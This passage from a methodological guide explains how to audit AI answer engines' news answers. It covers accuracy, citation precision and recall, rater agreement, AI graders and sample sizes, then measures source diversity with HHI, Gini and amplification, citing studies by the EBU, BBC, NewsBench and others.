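Real questions also contain mistakes. When Suzgun and colleagues added small false details to their questions, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the weakest model accepted the invented facts 64% of the time. Other questions repeat propaganda. After Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that six chatbots handled 30 such questions better than four search engines did. It made sense to include search engines because many people who gave up on chatbots would go back to ordinary search.

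Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but overstate how accurate engines are. Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions with and without answer options, and accuracy fell from 87% with them to about 70% without.

### Collecting the answers

Auditors should collect answers from the app or website that readers use. The API, the interface through which other software calls a model, is quicker to use, but its settings and search tools may differ. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) put 3,135 political news prompts to four models through their APIs, with the same instructions and a high level of reasoning for each. This makes the comparison between models fair, but someone using a free app may get a weaker answer. The EBU used the free consumer versions with their default settings. An auditor who needs thousands of answers could use the API for most of them and put about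 100 of the same questions to the app as a check.

For each answer, the auditor should save the text, the links and where they appear, the date, the language and the product version. The auditor should also save a copy of every linked page, because newspapers edit articles after publishing them. Google's API returns redirect addresses, which Suzgun and colleagues couldn't resolve automatically, so somebody may have to open each one and record where it leads.

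The EBU's method of collecting answers affected its results in two ways. Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted their blocks for the test, so the assistants had better access to news than they usually do. Each question also began with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which few readers would type. The EBU suspects this instruction is why Gemini so often attributed claims to a broadcaster without linking to it.

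Asking each question only once can miss errors, because answers change. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes a few clear inconsistencies, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain errors, so auditors break it into claims and check each one. Wilde and colleagues use a language model to pull out every statement that might be checkable, then keep only those that make sense by themselves, are specific enough to check, contain only one assertion, and preserve the meaning they had in the answer.

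The invented Eastmere answer makes four claims: the council closed the footbridge on Monday, it had spent £2.4 million on repairs, its engineers had warned that the bridge was beyond repair, and two councillors have resigned. It also implies that the warning came before the spending, which matters more to the councillors than any of the four. A checker who checked only these four claims would miss an error in the order of events.

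ChatGPT gave the BBC an answer in which Merseyside Police reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration. The police had actually reopened it while his appeal was under way, and the BBC's journalist thought the mistake unfair enough to the force to prompt an editorial complaint. Auditors should therefore list claims about order and cause separately, and have someone read the whole answer for missing context.

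### Citation precision and recall

Citation recall is the share of claims needing support that have it. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. If an answer makes eight claims that need support and its citations support five of them, recall is 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%. If the answer has ten citations and seven support their claims, precision is 7 ÷ 10, or 70%. The seven good citations cover only five claims because two of the claims have two each.

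Precision and recall are each easy to game when measured alone. An engine that correctly cited one claim in an eight-claim answer and left the other seven uncited would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 12.5%. An engine that put five links after every sentence would probably raise its recall and lower its precision.

Before they start, auditors need to decide which claims need support. A casualty figure or an accusation needs a citation, but a commonly known fact, such as Paris being in France, does not. Auditors also need to decide how to score a page that supports only half a claim. The strict rule, counting it as no support, is easier to apply consistently. Finally, they need to choose between pooling all the citations and averaging the scores of separate answers. If one answer has seven good citations out of ten and another has one out of one, the average is 85% but the pooled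 figure is 73%.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), an early test of this kind, used human raters and reported an average precision of 74.5%, with engines ranging from 63.6% to 89.5%. Recall was 58.7% for Bing Chat and 67.6% for NeevaAI. These products are too old for the results to show much about current engines, but the measures are still useful.

Counting citations is no substitute for checking accuracy. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth of six models for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and ranked third. They found no significant link between citation rate and accuracy, although with six models they could have detected only a very strong one.

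### Checking claims against the facts

Precision and recall measure whether the linked page supports a claim, but the page may be wrong. The Eastmere story shows the four possible results.

| | Linked page supports the claim | Linked page doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | The answer links the closure to the council's notice | The answer links the closure to a tourist website that doesn't mention it |
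| **Claim is false** | The Albion Daily misprints the cost as £4.2 million, and the answer repeats the figure with a link | The answer gives a cost that no article contains |

A true claim with a bad link doesn't mislead readers about the facts, but they can't check it and the wrong website gets the credit. The usual remedy is to fix how the software attaches links. A false claim copied faithfully from a newspaper scores perfectly on citation precision, and the remedy is to choose sources better. Copilot made this kind of mistake when it told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006 that was nearly 20 years out of date.

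Checkers also need to know when the engine gave its answer. The EBU and Wilde and colleagues both told raters to judge answers by the facts as of that date, so that later events wouldn't cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

Treating one article as the answer key is risky. Suzgun and colleagues drew each question from a single BBC story, so they marked some defensible answers wrong, such as the one about Indian sailors. Other answers taken from a related source were wrong, such as a figure for crude oil imports when the question concerned all imports. Accepting every answer taken from a related source would have raised overall accuracy from 88% to 92%, so wrongly rejected answers account for at most four points. The McGill audit also compared answers with one chosen article, so it could penalize an engine for using another newsroom's independent report. A journalist can avoid most of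 this by writing the answer key before seeing any answers and listing every figure that a reliable source supports, with its date and scope.

Auditors should count refusals separately. If one engine answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, and another declines 30 of them and gets ten of the other 70 wrong, the second has a lower error rate but is less useful. The EBU left refusals out of its ratings, which made little difference because the assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU also cites OpenAI researchers who argue that tests which give no credit for admitting uncertainty teach models to guess.

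### Rating blind and reporting agreement

The journalists who rate the answers shouldn't know which product wrote them. The EBU removed the assistants' names before 271 journalists rated the answers. Layout can still reveal the product, as with Perplexity's long lists of links, so it helps to put all the answers in one format. A shared list of error types also keeps raters consistent. For example, the toolkit published with the EBU's report separates invented links from syndicated articles credited to the wrong outlet.

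At least two people should rate each answer independently, and the auditor should publish how often they agreed. The raw percentage can be misleading when errors are rare, because raters will often agree by chance. If two raters each mark 90% of claims as true, they will agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, that is only eight of the 18 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, or a score of 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance in much the same way, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

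Wilde and colleagues found that fact-checkers agreed little about whether claims were true, with an alpha of 0.39. Experts agreed much more on what type of source an answer cited (0.83) and even on whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72). Most of the disagreement about truth was over how strictly to read a claim, and senior experts settled these cases. For example, it isn't clear how much evidence would show that "most states" openly criticise the UN Security Council's legitimacy. With agreement this low, a gap of a few points between two engines could come from which rater saw which answers, so the same people should rate both.

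The EBU report gives no figure for agreement. Its project teams checked every significant fault the journalists recorded, but the report describes no similar check of the answers they passed. This process would catch unfair criticism more reliably than missed errors.

### What the EBU and the BBC found

The EBU's test ran from 24 May to 10 June 2025 and involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising, and whether they separated opinion from fact. They found a significant issue in 45% of the answers and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%), missing context (14%) and confusing opinion with fact (6%).

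The table shows the share of each assistant's answers that had a significant issue. Except in the first two columns, the percentages are calculated from the EBU's published counts.

| Assistant | Any type | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context | Direct quotes (only answers with quotes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% | 11% |
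| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% | 20% |

Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors but by far the most sourcing problems, which illustrates why accuracy and sourcing need separate scores. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result. In the same report, they ask for more control over how AI companies use their work and ask policymakers to hold those companies to account. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is suing OpenAI. Journalists are also likely to notice small changes to their own outlet's reports that an outsider would let pass. Spain's RTVE, for instance, objected that ChatGPT said a French politician lacked "experience" when its source had suggested he lacked "preparation".

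The BBC's journalists may have been biased, but they knew the stories well enough to spot errors that others would miss. They found that Perplexity had invented two quotations about a bin strike in Birmingham and altered another. The BBC also reported that the assistants had improved since its first test, which doesn't help its case for regulation. The best way to measure any bias would be to have journalists from unrelated newsrooms rate a sample of the same answers, and publish the difference in ratings.

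The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures, so the EBU had probably not yet repeated the study and published new results. The 2025 results are best used as a baseline, since the assistants have changed a great deal since then.

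### Newer results

NewsBench gives figures for models that were current in May 2026.

| Model | Answers with at least one false claim | Claims per answer | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

A larger share of Claude's claims than Grok's were false, but slightly more of Grok's answers contained a false claim. The share of answers with an error depends heavily on their length. If 4% of claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with five claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with 17 claims has a 50% chance. An engine can therefore improve this score by writing shorter answers. Claude also had the highest score for source quality, and GPT-5.5 one of the lowest, so reliable outlets don't guarantee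 accurate answers.

These error rates may be too low because raters marked a claim as false only when evidence clearly contradicted it, so a claim that nobody could confirm counted as true. Under citation recall, the same claim would count as unsupported if its link didn't back it up.

In Full Fact's benchmark of 22 questions on matters such as voter ID and asylum support, chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the sensitive topics. But they sometimes gave outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Results were worse in August, when Full Fact (2026) asked about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation even after Full Fact had published its fact checks.

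### Comparing languages

The EBU asked assistants the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Each broadcaster also asked the assistants to use its own reporting and had its own journalists rate the answers, so a higher error rate in one country could come from the language, the reporting or the raters.

In a 2025 study, Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai asked Microsoft's Copilot about a single event, Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, in five languages (Karlstad University, *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News*, 2025). According to *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, they found that Copilot tended to favour mainstream outlets.

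The same design also works for testing misattribution, meaning claims credited to an outlet that didn't publish them. For each language, a checker who reads it opens every link, searches the named outlet's site and records whether the outlet published the claim. Because the event and the product stay the same, a consistently higher misattribution rate in one language is good evidence that the engine credits sources less accurately in that language.

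### Using AI to grade answers

Journalists can't check tens of thousands of claims every month, so large audits rely on language models as graders. These models do well when they have a correct answer to compare with. In a study by Suzgun and colleagues, three models from different companies graded 850 written answers and all agreed on 94.7%. Deciding whether a claim is true by searching the web is much harder. The grader in NewsBench was far more reliable when it accepted claims than when it rejected them.

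Wrongly rejecting true claims distorts the measured error rate most when errors are rare. Suppose an engine makes 1,000 claims, of which 40 are false, and a grader catches 80% of the false claims but also rejects 5% of the true ones. It flags 32 false claims and 48 true ones, so the measured error rate is 8% when the true rate is 4%. If the company then halves its errors to 20, the grader flags 16 false claims and 49 true ones, and the measured rate falls only to 6.5%.

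An auditor can correct for this by having journalists check a random sample of the claims the grader accepted and of those it rejected, then adjusting the total. The check also reveals mistakes by the journalists. Senior fact-checkers for NewsBench reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had accepted but the grader had rejected. In 60% of them, the grader was right or the claim was doubtful. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

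A grader may also favour models from its own company. NewsBench's fact-checking grader combined GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 also had by far the best accuracy score. The score may well be deserved, but Wilde and colleagues could check by repeating the grading with another company's model.

### How many answers an audit needs

An error rate from a sample is an estimate. If journalists find errors in 20% of 400 answers, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400), or 2 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so the true rate is probably between 16% and 24%. Halving the width of that range takes four times as many answers.

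Detecting an improvement takes a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 15% at the usual 95% confidence level, an auditor needs about 7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05², or about 900, answers from each version of the engine. The 7.84 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 80% chance of detection.

In the BBC's two tests of AI assistants, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. That 14-point fall has an uncertainty of about eight points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, with an uncertainty of about seven points, so accuracy may not have improved. The second test also used different questions and, for three of the four assistants, free versions instead of paid ones.

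This arithmetic assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to the same question usually aren't. Suppose an auditor gets 400 answers by asking 40 questions ten times each, and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.3. The 400 answers are then equivalent to only about 108 independent ones (400 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3)), and the uncertainty rises from four points to between seven and eight. Asking more questions is therefore usually better than repeating the same ones, unless the aim is to measure consistency. Claims from the same answer aren't independent either, so an auditor shouldn't treat 100 answers with 17 claims each as 1,700 independent claims.

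An auditor can save work by asking both versions of a product the same questions and checking only the answers that changed. If the new version corrects 10% of the answers and gets another 5% wrong that the old version got right, the error rate falls by five percentage points, and about 470 questions are enough to detect the drop.

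## Measuring the diversity of the sources cited

A diversity audit counts which sources an AI answer engine cites across many answers and compares the counts with a benchmark for a fair spread. An auditor who only checks claims one at a time won't notice if accurate answers nearly all come from three newsrooms. Disagreement about results mostly comes from the choice of benchmark. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about Google's AI Overviews, partly because one compared them with the audiences of news sites and the other with Google's ordinary search results.

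### What can be diverse

Auditors usually count outlets, but this overstates diversity when several outlets have the same owner. Sources can also differ in political leaning, place and language. The diversity of viewpoints in the answer is a separate measure, because newspapers with different owners may all quote the same minister.

Timothy Koskie, a researcher at the University of Sydney, studied where the sources came from in 434 news summaries that Microsoft's Copilot wrote for a user in Australia. According to the University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026), only about a fifth of the summaries linked to Australian media, and for three of the seven prompts Copilot cited no Australian source. But the prompts, which Copilot had recommended, asked for things like the top global news stories, and an Australian newspaper often isn't the best source for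 those. Questions about Australian councils, courts and companies would better test whether Copilot cites local newsrooms too rarely.

Copied stories raise the number of outlets cited without adding any reporting. An auditor can therefore trace a sample of citations back to the newsrooms that originated the stories, then apply the measures below to both the outlet counts and the newsroom counts.

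### The measures, worked through one example

Suppose eight outlets cover a country's news. The table gives each one's share of an engine's citations and its share of readers' visits.

| Outlet | Share of citations | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% |
| B | 20% | 20% |
| C | 10% | 15% |
| D | 10% | 10% |
| E | 5% | 10% |
| F | 5% | 10% |
| G | 5% | 5% |
| H | 5% | 5% |

The simplest measure is the share of citations that goes to the most-cited outlets. Researchers often use the top 20, but with eight outlets the top two are enough, and they have 60% of the citations. Auditors should also state the denominator. In IPPR's British test, the share of ChatGPT's answers that cited the Guardian was more than twice the Guardian's share of the news links. Tobitt reported that the most-cited outlet had 34% of the news links on average across the four products IPPR tested.

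The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) takes every outlet into account. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares, so large outlets count for much more than small ones. For the citations it is 40² + 20² + 10² + 10² + 4 × 5², or 2,300. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of sources, here 4.3. The engine cites eight outlets, but its citations are as concentrated as if it had divided them equally among 4.3. The traffic shares give an HHI of 1,600, or an effective number of 6.3.

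Amplification is the citation HHI divided by the baseline HHI. Here it is 2,300 ÷ 1,600, or 1.44, so the engine's citations are 44% more concentrated than readers' visits.

Suppose that A and C have the same owner. Their combined shares are 50% of citations and 40% of traffic, so the HHIs rise to 3,100 and 2,350, but amplification falls to 1.32. Merging two shares adds twice their product to the HHI, which is 800 points for citations (2 × 40 × 10) and 750 for traffic (2 × 25 × 15). Because the increases are almost equal, the ratio between the HHIs shrinks. An engine can therefore look better on amplification when it is measured by owner rather than by outlet, simply because readers' visits are already concentrated in a few companies.

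The Gini index measures inequality. It is the average gap between the citation counts of every pair of outlets, divided by twice the average count. For *U* outlets, where outlet *i* has *xᵢ* citations and the average is *x̄*, the formula is Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2U²x̄). The index runs from 0, when every outlet has the same number of citations, towards 1, when one outlet has nearly all of them. In the example it is 0.43 for citations and 0.29 for traffic.

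### Why rarely cited outlets raise the Gini index

Suppose the eight outlets' shares represent 100 citations, and the engine then cites ten more outlets once each. No outlet has lost a citation, and readers have ten new sources. The HHI falls from 2,300 to about 1,910, and the effective number rises from 4.3 to 5.2. But the Gini index rises from 0.43 to 0.64, because the ten new outlets have far fewer citations than A.

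The same thing happens in real data. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Kai-Cheng Yang of Northeastern University analysed about 24,000 conversations from AI Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI models and choose the better answer. The conversations date from March to May 2025, so the models are now old. Yang found that 9% of the roughly 366,000 citations went to news sites, divided as follows.

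| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News citations | 7,643 | 5,396 | 19,826 |
| Different news outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share going to the top 20 outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Centre outlets | 85.2% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

(Yang's text gives the centre shares for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but then Google's three shares would add up to 102%.)

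Google's models gave a larger share of their news citations to their top 20 outlets than Perplexity's did, yet Perplexity has the higher Gini index. Yang attributes this to Perplexity citing far more outlets, many of them only once or twice. Sample size probably adds to the effect, because Perplexity's models made nearly four times as many news citations as Google's, and a larger sample turns up more rare outlets. Auditors comparing Gini indices should draw the same number of citations from each engine.

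The HHI separates the companies more clearly than the Gini index, on which OpenAI and Perplexity are only 0.06 apart. Yang doesn't report the HHI, but the published shares of the top 20 outlets are enough to estimate it. OpenAI's is about 800, or 12 effective outlets, mainly because Reuters had 22.8% of its citations and the AP 12.2%. Google's is at most about 125 and Perplexity's at most about 105, which means at least roughly 80 and 90 effective outlets.

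These rankings may be out of date. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) found an average Gini index of 0.68 for ChatGPT and 0.78 for Google's AI Mode in early 2026. It covered citations to all kinds of websites, on topics such as telecommunications and sporting goods, so its figures are a poor guide to news, but they are a reason not to assume that OpenAI's products still have the most concentrated citations.

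In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found no significant link between users' choices and either the political leaning or the quality of the outlets cited. Users preferred longer answers. They may still care about sources, since many probably never looked at the links and most of the questions weren't political. But a company that relies on user ratings to improve its product won't learn from them that its sources are becoming narrower or worse.

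### Comparing citations with readers' visits

The broadest comparison with traffic is by Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*. They used Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata to find the owners of 9,761 news sites, then added Similarweb's traffic estimates to calculate concentration in 77 countries. Grouping outlets by owner multiplied a country's HHI by a median of 1.3.

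In countries where the largest owner had a bigger share of traffic, journalists reported more pressure from owners (a correlation of 0.36 across 55 countries). When concentration was measured by outlet instead of by owner, it had no significant correlation with that pressure.

Carragher and Carley took their AI citation counts from Ahrefs, a company that sells search data and logs how five AI systems answer questions from Google's "People also ask" boxes. The figures below are the median amplification across countries.

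| System | Amplification by outlet | Amplification by owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

Depending on the system, citations were more concentrated than traffic in 67% to 86% of countries. The systems' rankings of outlets also resembled one another more than they resembled the traffic ranking. The typical correlation between a system's ranking and the traffic ranking was 0.51. If traffic were the only thing two systems had in common, their rankings should correlate at about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51), but the actual figure was 0.65. The systems therefore share some other preference, which can't be identified from these data.

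Several things could inflate these figures. Ahrefs' questions are mostly in English and lean towards the United States, so they sample news from countries such as Vietnam poorly. Carragher and Carley note that AI systems cite few sources by design, so some extra concentration may be unavoidable. Their ownership labels cover 70% of traffic but only 29% of sites, and countries with thin coverage look more concentrated than they are. They recommend treating the AI results as hypotheses for longer studies to test.

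Small samples also raise the HHI. Even if an engine cited outlets in proportion to their traffic, the HHI of *n* independent citations would exceed the traffic HHI by an average of (10,000 − traffic HHI) ÷ *n*. In the eight-outlet example, a sample of 20 citations would add 420 points to the traffic HHI of 1,600, so an auditor would report an amplification of 1.26 where there was none. With 2,000 citations, the error is about four points. An auditor can correct for this bias by calculating (*n* × sample HHI − 10,000) ÷ (*n* − 1). The bias could account for some of the amplification in small countries, where few AI answers cite local outlets.

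Pooling citations from several engines can make each engine's sources look less concentrated than they are. If one engine cited only Reuters and another cited only the BBC the same number of times, each would have an HHI of 10,000, but their combined citations would have an HHI of 5,000. Carragher and Carley avoid this by calculating a figure for each system before averaging.

Pooling an engine's answers can also mislead, because a reader sees one answer at a time. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put about 56,000 queries to six AI search engines and to ordinary Google and Bing. The AI engines cited 3.4 websites per answer on average, compared with 7.3 on a page of ordinary results. An engine that cited a different outlet each time could have a very low overall HHI while showing only one outlet per answer.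 Auditors should therefore also publish the average number of independent newsrooms per answer.

### The American merger comparison

In October 2026 Paramount Skydance completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. Carragher and Carley calculate that combining the two groups raises the HHI, a measure of concentration, of American news traffic by 9.9%. If all unpaid search traffic instead passed through AI Overviews, and readers visited outlets in proportion to the overviews' citations, they calculate that the HHI would rise by 33.3% in America and by 26.3% in the median country. They argue that policy on AI and platforms may now matter more than merger control.

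The scenario is a useful warning but a weak forecast, because Google withholds overviews from some news searches and readers seldom click the links inside them. Traffic may therefore shrink without being redistributed in this way. The percentages also don't show the level of concentration. If the American HHI were 600, a rise of a third would take it to 800, still equivalent to more than 12 owners of equal size.

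The comparison with mergers does raise a fair question about oversight. Regulators reviewed the Paramount deal, and twelve state attorneys general challenged it. Google can change which outlets its overviews cite with a software update that no media regulator examines. A later update could undo the harm, while a merger is much harder to reverse.

### State-controlled media in a country's own language

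Carragher and Carley found no sign that AI systems favoured state-controlled outlets when questions were in English. They found a different pattern in the AI Search Arena data, in which 40% of the questions are in other languages. They examined 2,961 citations from 16 countries, where people had asked in their country's main language and the AI systems had cited that country's own outlets. The systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of these citations, compared with 6.0% when the questions were in English.

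The 1.65 ratio reflects AI systems under-citing large commercial outlets rather than over-citing large state-controlled ones. State-controlled outlets received about as many citations as their traffic would predict (1.01 times), while similar commercial outlets received far fewer (0.61 times).

The result also depends heavily on two countries. Russia and China account for about nine in ten citations to state-controlled media across the ten countries the paper lists. A question in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as one in English, and a question in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many to Chinese state media. When the researchers gave each country equal weight, the tilt was no longer statistically significant.

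The problem is still serious for readers of Russian and Chinese. Part of the cause may be that the Russian and Chinese governments restrict independent newsrooms, so an engine searching in those languages will find fewer independent articles. An engine could partly correct for this by also searching in a second language and translating what it finds.

### Which baseline is fair?

Amplification depends on the baseline as much as on the engine. The next table compares the eight-outlet engine's citations, which have an HHI of 2,300, with different baselines. The third row assumes that outlets A to H, in order, produce 45%, 25%, 5%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 0% of the country's original reporting.

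| Baseline | HHI of the baseline | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1,600 | 1.44 |
| Equal shares | 1,250 | 1.84 |
| Share of original reporting | 2,850 | 0.81 |

Using **traffic** as the baseline means treating readers' present habits as fair. It is the easiest baseline to obtain, and it suits a regulator who wants to know whether AI is changing the market. But search engines helped to create those habits, so an outlet that Google has always ranked low starts with a low "fair" share. A traffic baseline also favours outlets that run celebrity stories and penalises newspapers whose paywalls turn casual readers away.

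**Equal shares** treat every outlet as equally deserving, which appeals to small publishers, but the result depends almost entirely on which outlets are listed. With 100 outlets instead of eight, the baseline HHI would be 100 and the same engine's amplification would be 23. A three-person website also gets the same share as a national newsroom, and an owner could gain by splitting one site into five.

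If citations are a reward for **original reporting**, OpenAI's reliance on Reuters and the AP in 2025 may have been less unfair than its HHI suggests, because the two agencies supply much of the news that other outlets print. An engine that linked to twenty reprints instead would look more diverse but credit the wrong newsrooms. However, nobody has good data on who reports what. Tracing facts to their first publisher is possible but tends to favour large, fast newsrooms. The number of reporters is a rough substitute, and Australia and Canada already collect staff figures to divide up their news funds.

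A fourth option is to compare AI answers with ordinary search results, which can reverse the conclusion. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran about 55,000 trending American searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. The five most-cited websites received 20.0% of the overviews' citations but 47.0% of the links on the first page of results. For the top 100, the shares were 57.1% and 72.3%. Zhang and colleagues likewise found lower Gini indices for all six AI engines than for Google and Bing.

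Citations in AI Overviews are more concentrated than news audiences but less concentrated than the search results beneath them. Both findings can be true because they use different baselines. Xu and colleagues also counted every kind of website, including YouTube and Wikipedia, and half their searches were about sport. But a company could truthfully quote only the second finding, and a publisher only the first. An audit should therefore name its baseline in the same sentence as its result, and preferably use two baselines.

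Amplification also ignores which outlets get the citations, whatever the baseline. If the engine reversed the traffic shares, giving H 25% of citations and A 5%, the HHI would still be 1,600 and amplification exactly 1. To detect this, the auditor can add up the absolute differences between each outlet's citation share and its baseline share and halve the total, which gives the proportion of citations that would have to move to match the baseline. That proportion is 15% for the original engine and 40% for the reversed one. Such mismatches also occur in practice. Carragher and Carley found that the most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries.

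### Do the engines lean left?

In Yang's data, the engines cited between 20 and 48 left-leaning outlets for every right-leaning one, although most citations were to centrist outlets. Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. Whether that is right depends first on how the outlets were labelled.

The labels come from *DomainDemo*, for which Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025) matched 1.5 million Twitter users to American voter records and calculated who shared links to each website between 2011 and 2022. A score of −1 means that Democrats did nearly all the sharing, and +1 means that Republicans did. Yang counted outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning.

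This works reasonably well for American outlets but badly for foreign ones. An American who shares an article from El País is probably more likely than average to be a Democrat, but we learn little about El País from that. Twelve entries in the three companies' top-20 lists are labeled left-leaning, and eight of them are foreign: El País, Le Monde, Al Jazeera, The Hindu, the Chinese portal Sina (twice) and the Russian business site RBC (twice). The American label "left-leaning" makes little sense for a Chinese portal that works under government censorship. Khan and colleagues assigned no leaning to European and Chinese outlets because they found no reliable measure.

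Yang's statistics also point to this problem. After adjusting for topic and AI company, the share of left-leaning citations was about ten percentage points higher in answers to people in Russia and Mexico than in answers to people in the United States. One would expect this gap if the engines cited local outlets and the American scores labelled them left-leaning. The published lists cover too few citations to show how much of the lean would disappear without foreign outlets, but someone could check using Yang's data.

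The scoring can also err in the other direction. The thresholds put the New York Times, CNN and the Guardian in the centre, where many conservatives would not place them. And the presence of foreign outlets can't explain why right-leaning outlets are almost absent.

Differences in crawler access don't explain the political skew in citations either. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) checked the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets and found that 58.0% of neutral outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones blocked OpenAI's training crawler. If access alone determined citations, right-leaning outlets would be cited more than their share of outlets. The blocks might shift some citations from the centre to the left, but fewer outlets block ChatGPT-User, the agent that fetches pages for users, so the effect on answers is probably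 smaller than these figures imply.

Reliability is a more likely cause. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that OpenAI's search models tended to cite sources that were left-leaning and highly rated for credibility. If right-leaning outlets have lower ratings on average, an engine that looks for reliable sources will cite fewer of them. Conservatives who think the ratings are biased will not accept this as a justification.

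Some of the lean may come from search itself. Zhang and colleagues used different labels, from Media Bias/Fact Check, and found that the average source leaned left in all eight products they tested, including ordinary Google and Bing. The models seem to add to the lean, since Dai and colleagues found that models cited left-leaning outlets more often even when given one article from each side.

British results show a similar pattern without relying on American scores. IPPR found the Telegraph in 4% of ChatGPT's answers, GB News in 3% and the Daily Mail in none, all far behind the Guardian. But the Telegraph has a paywall and the Guardian doesn't, so we can't tell from this test whether the gap reflects politics or access.

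It is better to score outlets by their audience in the country concerned. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, which studied an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union, before a referendum on reopening membership talks. They used a national survey to calculate each outlet's skew, meaning the share of its readers on the right minus the share on the left. Across 287 web-search answers, the citations to surveyed outlets had an average skew of +0.17, to the right of the population, whose skew was close to zero. The service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source.

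A few days later the researchers asked the same model the same questions, with a nearly identical prompt but a different output format for the citations. This time the skew was −0.01, and RÚV received 50 citations, about 4% of the total. A political lean found in one run can disappear in the next, so auditors should repeat the whole test on several days.

### Viewpoints within one answer

Scores for outlets can't show whether an answer is one-sided. Einarsson and colleagues make this point about their own method, in which experts flagged unsuitable sources one by one. Every source can pass while the answer gives only one side of a contested question. Their reviewers often objected to opinion pieces, and an answer that rests on a single opinion piece may repeat its argument as fact. Einarsson and colleagues recommend scoring the balance of the whole answer separately.

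An auditor can measure the diversity of viewpoints by listing the main positions on each contested question, and who holds them, before collecting any answers. Two raters then record which positions each answer reports and whether it attributes them. An answer about Iceland's referendum might do well on every measure of concentration, citing four newspapers with four owners and a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,500, the lowest possible with four sources, yet report only the government's case for talks.

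## Balancing reliability against diversity

Adding outlets to an AI answer can make it more or less accurate, depending mostly on whether those outlets did their own reporting and how reliable they are. Designers therefore need a rule for when to add a source. They also need to decide why they want a variety of sources, because a rule that suits one purpose can work against another.

### When the two goals agree

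As in the ferry fire example, a disagreement between independent sources may be the only sign that one of them is wrong.

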